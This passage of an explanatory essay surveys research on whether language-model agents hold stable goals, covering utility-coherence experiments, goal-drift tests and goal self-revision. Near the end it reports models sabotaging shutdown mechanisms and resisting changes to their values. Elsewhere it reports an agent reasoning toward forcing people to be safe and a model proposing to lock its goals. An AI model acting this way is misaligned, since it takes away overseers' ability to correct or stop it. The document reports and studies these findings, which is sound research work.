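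If reflection supplies no motive, it may seem odd that people revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are hard to reconcile with this, because they decide that a cause matters more than eating. Dung also suggests that AIs may differ from humans in that training sets their final goals independently of their reasoning.

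Totschnig's argument fails against a true paperclip maximiser. He assumes that every goal depends on a further value, but a terminal goal by definition doesn't. The maximiser can want paperclips without believing they are worth making. This standard reply, however, depends on the assumption that the AI has a terminal goal that everything else must serve, which is what nostalgebraist asked people to justify. If an AI has many values, one of them might be a wish to act only for good reasons, and that wish could already give it a motive to revise the others.

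*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) questions whether it is irrational for an agent to abandon its goal. A critic in an online discussion of the paper illustrates the dispute with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, so she never finishes the wall.

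By Southan and colleagues' reasoning, she is never irrational. On the first day she works towards her goal, and on the second she no longer has it, so she isn't failing at anything she wants. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

Whether Marian should press the button depends on what she cares about. If she wants the wall to be blue, she should press it. If she only wants not to fail at whatever goal she has at the time, she has no reason to. The paperclip maximiser wants there to be paperclips, so it resembles the Marian who presses the button. Southan and colleagues claim only that the principle of taking the means to one's ends doesn't forbid an AI from abandoning its goals. They don't predict that AIs will do so, and in the discussion they accept that an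 AI might preserve its goals for other reasons.

Dennis points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a response to Totschnig, that an agent with an imperfect model of the world could also change its goal by mistake. Unlike Totschnig, she thinks an AI with an unchanging utility function can be fully autonomous. If its function were the good of humanity, it might make paperclips until there were enough and then turn to something else, choosing its own projects much as a person does.

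### Language models that think about their goals

An AI agent built from a language model usually has no line of code that defines its terminal goal. Developers train it to be helpful and harmless, and to carry out whatever task a user gives it. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) that a more capable agent of this kind would have reason to ask what its goal really is.

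He imagines an agent sorting product reviews. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was sorting them and remembers that it was trying to find out how good the product is. It asks why it wanted to know that and remembers that the user asked. Usually it will stop there and deliver the result. But checking each task against its larger purpose is a useful habit, and one day the agent may go further and ask why it does what users ask, a question its training doesn't clearly answer.

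The agent might conclude that it has no goal beyond following instructions, or that it should be helpful as its developers intended. But it might also decide that its own notes to itself count as instructions, so it doesn't need people at all, or that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd doesn't claim to know which conclusion is likely. He worries that an agent that imagines itself in charge of the world is applying its training to a situation far from any it was trained on.

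A language-model agent's goal can also change when the agent writes summaries of its own reflections and consults them later, as many agents do. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) warns that these summaries can distort earlier goals, even when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. For example, a summary might shorten "make as many clips as you can, but stop the press at night" to "make as many clips as you can". If later summaries build on that one, the condition is permanently lost.

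Early evidence on self-modification shows more stability, at least in the values models express. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found three values that every model expressed in most of its runs, but cautions that consistently expressing a value doesn't guarantee acting on it.

Herd thinks reflection could eventually make an agent's goals much harder to change. Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and stamps. It realises that effort spent on one can't go to the other, and that its future self might neglect whichever it now considers more important. It then has a reason to rank its goals and bind its future self to the ranking. When Herd tried the idea on Claude Opus 4.1, the model suggested, unprompted, that it could prevent its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

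Herd once hoped that an agent would make its goals permanent early and so preserve the ones its developers had given it. He now thinks this is unlikely without deliberate effort, because the agent would first try to work out which goals mattered most. It might reinterpret them in the process and then protect the new interpretation.

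## Do today's language models behave like maximisers with stable goals?

Herd's account of how an agent might settle its own goals is mostly a prediction about future systems. But researchers can already test how consistently language models choose between outcomes and how long they stick to an instruction.

An experiment might test whether a model's preferences are coherent at one time, whether the model keeps following an instruction through a long task, or whether it has a terminal goal that survives attempts to change it. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. The agent that wanted clips on Monday and staples on Tuesday had coherent preferences on both days but no lasting goal. A model with a stable terminal goal of its own might abandon an instruction once following it no longer served that goal.

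### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherent preferences in more than twenty language models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour one letter.

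Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They chose the pairs in rounds, focusing on outcomes that seemed close in utility and those that had appeared in few comparisons.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. It assumes that the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a variance of σ²(x), so the probability that the model chooses x over y is:

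P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. For example, suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose the kayak 73% of the time.

Some utility function will always fit a robot's twitches, but the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' preferences could have failed to fit. It gives each outcome a single average utility, and each outcome appears in many comparisons, so circular preferences would fit badly. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the function on comparisons they hadn't used to fit it, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models.

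In the larger models, the utilities could also be estimated quite accurately from internal activity. This suggests that something like a ranking exists inside these models, though it doesn't show that they use it to choose.

### Do the answers meet the axioms?

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a measure of completeness. Larger models more often chose the same outcome every time, whichever letter it had.

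The transitivity test calculated the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference are cyclic. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

One test of the expected-utility property added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Each lottery's utility was estimated from the model's choices, then compared with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

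The same was true of lotteries with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The error on these lotteries tended to be lower for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.68).

This test is fairly demanding because nothing guarantees that its utility scale will match the von Neumann–Morgenstern one. In the theorem, the distances between utilities come from choices between lotteries, while here they come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another. But a small average error could hide large violations, such as the ones Allais found in people, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't test independence and continuity separately.

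The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to an end. In one scenario, working hard makes a promotion more likely. Larger models valued the first step, here working hard, more closely in line with its likely results. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would always name it.

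All these experiments test coherence at one time. The models described what they would prefer in imaginary situations, and their answers cost them nothing.

### Indifferent, or unable to compare?

A model that has no preference between two outcomes must still answer "A" or "B". When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In close comparisons like this, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

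Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference. When they treated such answers as a 50–50 split, the utility functions fitted much better across a wide range of models. GPT-4o also responded sensibly to changes in the sum, choosing the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000.

These answers don't rule out a preferential gap, though. A small improvement, such as raising the offer to $3,100, would test for one, because GPT-4o should then choose the money if it is indifferent but might not if it has a gap. Raising the offer to $10,000 doesn't distinguish the two, because a large enough improvement can produce a preference even in an agent with a gap.

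A good fit doesn't rule out a gap either. Suppose the car has an average utility of 0 with a variance of 1, while $3,000 and $3,100 have average utilities of 0 and 0.1, each with a variance of 0.001. The formula predicts that the model will choose $3,100 over $3,000 about 99% of the time, but over the car only 54% of the time. An agent with a gap between the car and the money would give much the same answers, so the fitted function can represent the gap as random variation in the car's utility.

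Benavoli and colleagues point out that the same problem affects language model training, because the people who compare pairs of answers for developers usually can't say that two answers are impossible to compare.

A model's preferences might also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini using seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings and option labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

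A strong correlation means the overall ranking is stable, but some close comparisons could still change with the wording. All the versions also forced a choice, so they don't show what the models would do if allowed to decline.

### What the fitted utilities look like

The fitted utility functions cover money, government policies, other people's lives and much else, rather than a single quantity such as the number of paperclips. More capable models have more similar utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train large models on much of the same text.

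For quantities of a single good, GPT-4o's utility closely followed a logarithmic curve. If the same curve applied to gambles on paperclips, GPT-4o would be indifferent between 100 clips for certain and an even chance of 10 or 1,000. LessWrong's paperclip maximiser would take the gamble because it yields 505 clips on average.

Some of the trade-offs were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The utility function therefore describes a pattern across many answers, and that pattern can differ from what the model says about its values.

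Their results on delay are evidence against a stable maximiser. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by one month to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting closely and a constant discount factor poorly. Among models that gave consistent answers, hyperbolic discounting fitted the more capable ones better.

Mazeika and colleagues stress that hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to the distant future, but it also makes preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. By this measure, the more capable models had more coherent preferences at a single point in time but were more likely to abandon their plans. However, they may only have learned to answer as people do, and nobody asked GPT-4o the same questions a month later to check whether its answers had changed.

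### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He had asked four people to list 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The rankings were the impressions of only eleven people, and more capable entities may seem less coherent just because they do more things.

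Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a task that the model either passes or fails, we can calculate it from the pass rate:

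| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A high error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model makes many mistakes. It means that the mistakes it does make are mostly inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. They normally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

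On all these tasks, errors were more inconsistent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence and almost the same accuracy.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, although the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the general-knowledge test, while Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest questions.

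In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to get there reliably. The largest of these networks had only 5 million parameters, while the largest Qwen3 model in the study had over 6,000 times as many.

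Inconsistent errors are easier to correct if the system can try again. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten would cut it to a tenth. But an agent running a factory usually can't undo its actions and try again.

One general argument for expecting incoherence is that a language model produces a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and very few possible systems of this type would act as optimisers of a fixed objective. This argument is weak by itself, because training doesn't choose a system at random, and the measurements are better evidence.

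The measurements don't show that models lack a stable goal. A chess program that always tries to win will still lose some games, and its errors will look inconsistent if we score only the results. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 might try to answer every science question correctly but sometimes get confused. The experiments measure how consistent a model's results are across attempts at the same task, so they are closer to testing coherence at one time than testing whether a goal persists.

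Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They warn that if developers specify the objective badly, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models become more capable and other errors shrink. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the programmers of the paperclip maximiser specify its objective badly.

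### Keeping to an instruction

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of an imaginary investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start, to give the agent one of two goals, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no investment served both.

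Each run lasted 30 simulated quarters. News articles and emails from staff and investors contained arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change. If the agent put 80% of its available money into the right companies without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal, all four models drifted:

| Goal in the prompt | Pressure towards | Final drift scores |
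|---|---|---|
| Maximise profits | Lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Higher profits | 0.25 to 0.37 |

When the goal was profit, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. A firmer prompt telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift in all four models.

This tests whether models keep following an instruction. The models may have decided that the fund's owners would now want something different, especially since the most effective messages appealed to values such as helpfulness. A model with a terminal goal of being helpful might have changed its investments for the same reason that the factory owner refitted a plant after a rusty first batch.

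In another experiment, Arike and colleagues tested whether agents would start to treat a means as a goal in itself. They prompted the agents to make profits for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. When the fund reached a certain size, the agents had to notice this and return to the original goal.

The profit-making phase lasted up to 64 quarters and produced over 90,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought afterwards in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest ones it was slightly slow to sell its old investments. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the models were more likely to keep old investments that no longer served the goal than to buy new ones that didn't serve it.

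Arike and colleagues then investigated what causes this drift. When they replaced the profit-making phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so the length of the text doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with meaningless text, models increasingly failed to return to their task. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. A wrapper-mind, whose goal is separate from all its abilities, would not have this tendency.

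### Taking over from a model that drifted

Newer models have done much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Given a profit goal and a firm prompt, all five showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then gave each model the records of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let it manage the fund for another ten quarters. In a separate experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions, without announcing the change in a message.

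| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After a change of goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to return to it | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Usually drifted further | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to return to it | Usually adopted the new goal |
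| Qwen3-235B | Usually drifted further | Kept to the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept to the old goal after the prompt changed. It is at least as likely that it and Qwen3-235B just continued what they had been doing as that they were protecting their goals. The same habit looks like drift when the earlier behaviour was wrong and like goal preservation when it was right. Menon and colleagues can't say whether these models failed to notice the new instruction or chose to ignore it.

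The hardest test combined a record of earlier drift with a change from a temporary goal to a permanent one. After a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old investments.

How closely a model generally follows its system prompt doesn't predict how well it resists drift. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted badly elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed.

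Menon and colleagues also tested models in a simulated emergency room, where the instruction was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients in critical condition could die while they waited, and messages urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction, and most returned to it after taking over from a model that had drifted. It isn't obvious that we should want this, because a model that abandoned the instruction to save lives might have better values than one that followed it.

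### When training and instructions disagree

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts like this in programming tasks in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a rule to follow across twelve requests. Each rule favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued for the other value.

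GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were generally more likely to break a rule that went against privacy or security than one that protected privacy or security. In one experiment where comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the efficiency rule in every run by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest drift, by contrast, was away from privacy. Some violations that occurred without any pressure seem to have been ordinary mistakes.

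This is another test of whether an instruction persists. GPT-5 mini may have broken the efficiency rule because training gave it a lasting concern for security. We would need separate evidence of that concern, though, because inferring it from the drift and then using it to explain the drift would be circular. The projects were also small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two values.

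### Do models protect their preferences?

The agents in the drift experiments got their goals from a prompt. Arike and colleagues recommend that future work also study goals that models acquire in training, and they cite evidence from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Claude 3 Opus was one of the models that showed this behaviour.

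This is closer to a test of whether a terminal goal persists, and Omohundro would predict it from an agent that judges a change by its present values. But an agent with many loosely connected values could also resist a change to one of them. To show that a terminal goal persists, researchers would first have to identify a goal the model pursues for its own sake, then check that it still pursued that goal as it learned more or became more capable.

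Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to these futures when the preference was strong. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Each model only stated a preference about the future at one time, so the result doesn't show what the model would do or whether the preference lasts.

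Models may also resist being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models did this more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. The models persisted with a task someone had given them, which they could do without a terminal goal of their own.

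A model's answers about shutdown can also vary a lot. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, its answer changed on almost every attempt. They picked this question as an extreme example, but it shows that a single answer can be misleading.

Preferences that look coherent may also be easy for developers to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers a simulated assembly of US citizens gave to about 10,000 comparisons. This changed what the model preferred much more than how often it acted on its preferences. On new comparisons, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open questions on which it chose its own highest-utility option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%.
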